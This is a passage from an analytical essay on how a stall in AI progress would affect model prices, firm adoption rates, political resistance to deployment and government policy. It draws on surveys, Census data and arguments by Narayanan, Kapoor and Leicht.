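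The largest figures track the price of the cheapest model that can do a particular job, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few price-conscious buyers would choose. The index fell mostly in steps, when new models arrived that could do more for a similar price. Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

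Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task, which can differ from the price per token because a model with cheap tokens may use more of them. The data did not establish a fall, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

Zhu's results give reason to doubt that prices would keep falling throughout a plateau. If prices fall because better models arrive, a stall would remove one source of the decline. Small, cheap models could still catch up with the best ones, but after that, developers would have to make the same ability cheaper. They would have a strong incentive to, since they could no longer win customers with a more capable model.

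Lower prices would help some firms much more than others. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, about 20 percent said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*). Most of the rest presumably face other obstacles.

### How much of today's ability firms use

Surveys of AI adoption give very different answers depending on whom they ask and what they count as adoption.

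| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same measure, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Individuals in a US survey who use generative AI for work, November 2025 | About 41% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey that use AI regularly, mid-2026 | 89% |
| Respondents in McKinsey's survey who report any effect on profit | 37% |

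The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the third comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census figure for firms is low partly because a two-person shop counts as much as a bank. McKinsey's figure is high partly because over a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

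The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest used it (Poleg, 2026, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*). Older Census figures are not comparable, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to include uses outside the production of goods and services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

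Firms in the working paper expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months. If it kept rising by four percentage points every six months, it would take almost eight years to reach 80 percent. That 80 percent would include any firm that used a chatbot only to draft advertisements.

If models stopped improving today, firms would still have years of work learning to use them. In McKinsey's survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting any effect on profit had not risen in a year. The share of larger organisations putting AI agents into wide use rose from 27 to 40 percent, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent.

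### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow however capable AI becomes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate processes, each with its own pace. In their account, adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

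Their best-known example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. A better motor would not have brought those gains much sooner, because the owners still had to learn how to organise the work.

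On this view, a plateau would often make no difference to deployment. Suppose AI stalled when it could do 60 percent of the tasks in an economy, and firms could hand over 5 percent of all tasks each year. Firms would need 12 years to hand over everything AI could already do. A plateau that ended sooner would barely slow deployment, except where the tasks AI could not do prevented firms from using it for the others.

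The evidence from 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. In McKinsey's previous survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, and only about half that share reported a reduction a year later. But Allen reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the older, narrower Census question, grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

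### Resistance to fast deployment

*Homeostatic AI Progress*, by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, argues that fast deployment creates problems that then slow it down. A developer that suddenly gains millions of customers has to hire people for support, marketing and legal work, and may lose the culture that made it inventive. Customers also use computing power that the developer needs for training and cannot quickly replace. Finally, people who feel that AI threatens their jobs or their sense of what makes them human will demand restrictions. Leicht compares weaving, where machines arrived suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, with farming, where change came slowly enough for people to move and find other work.

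A plateau would ease the first two pressures. A developer that had stopped making breakthroughs would have less to lose by becoming an ordinary service company, and it could move computing power from training to serving customers. The third pressure would remain because it comes from AI's effects on people. Workers who had been replaced by a model would still be unhappy about it even if models had stopped improving.

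If human-level AI spread quickly, it could meet strong political resistance even during a plateau. That resistance would then be the limit on deployment, and further progress in AI would probably strengthen it.

### Human-level AI as a new employee

Both arguments assume that people have to decide to use AI and learn how. This may not be true of AI that can do a whole job. A skilled immigrant applies for an existing job, asks her colleagues how things work and starts to contribute within weeks, without her employer having to redesign the office. Human-level AI could do the same in any job that needs only a computer. If established firms refused to use it, AI could in principle help to start new firms that competed with them, so adoption would not depend on persuading every manager.

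This is a good reply for jobs where employers already hire remote workers. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed person, where somebody has to take the blame for mistakes, or where the work is physical. The comparison with a single immigrant also leaves out the effect of numbers, since one newcomer provokes little opposition but a million entering the same profession in one year would provoke the reaction Leicht describes. New firms also have to win customers from old ones, which can take years even with a better product.

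The effect of a plateau on adoption depends heavily on how complete the AI's abilities are. A system that can do 95 percent of a job still needs people to find the other 5 percent and organise the work around it, which is the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A system that learns nothing from its first months on the job would also need more supervision than a new employee. Adoption could therefore stay slow for decades if progress stalls slightly below human level, but it could be very fast if progress stalls slightly above that level.

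### What governments would gain and lose

Laws take years to write and enforce, so they often concern models that developers have already replaced. During a plateau, a government could study one generation of AI, pass a law about it and correct the law's mistakes while the same systems were still in use. It would also have more time to help people whose jobs had disappeared.

Policymakers might waste the extra time a plateau gives them. Leicht (2024) warns in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau can make politicians complacent. They see fewer new dangers, while companies press them to remove rules to revive progress. People who had predicted rapidly growing risks would seem to have raised a false alarm, and politicians might distrust their later warnings. This could happen even if the original warnings were right, because a plateau can delay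 a danger without removing it.

Leicht wrote this in August 2024, with less capable systems in mind. If AI stalled at human level, politicians could hardly ignore it, since it would be changing the work of millions of voters. But a government busy with unemployment and taxes might stop preparing for superintelligence, especially after several years without any sign of it.

During a plateau, firms would connect AI to their payments, records and machinery. If a new method then suddenly restarted progress, they could install the better models at once in systems that already depended on AI, and would have less chance to find faults in small trials. The new method might also bring different dangers, so rules and safety techniques designed for the old models might not work.

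Leicht advises campaigners to admit that progress may pause, so that a pause does not discredit them. He advises governments to spend less effort on rules based on particular predictions and more on staff who understand AI and have the access and tools to examine new systems. Such staff would be useful whether a plateau lasted two years or twenty, though the government would have to keep paying them even when they had little new to report.
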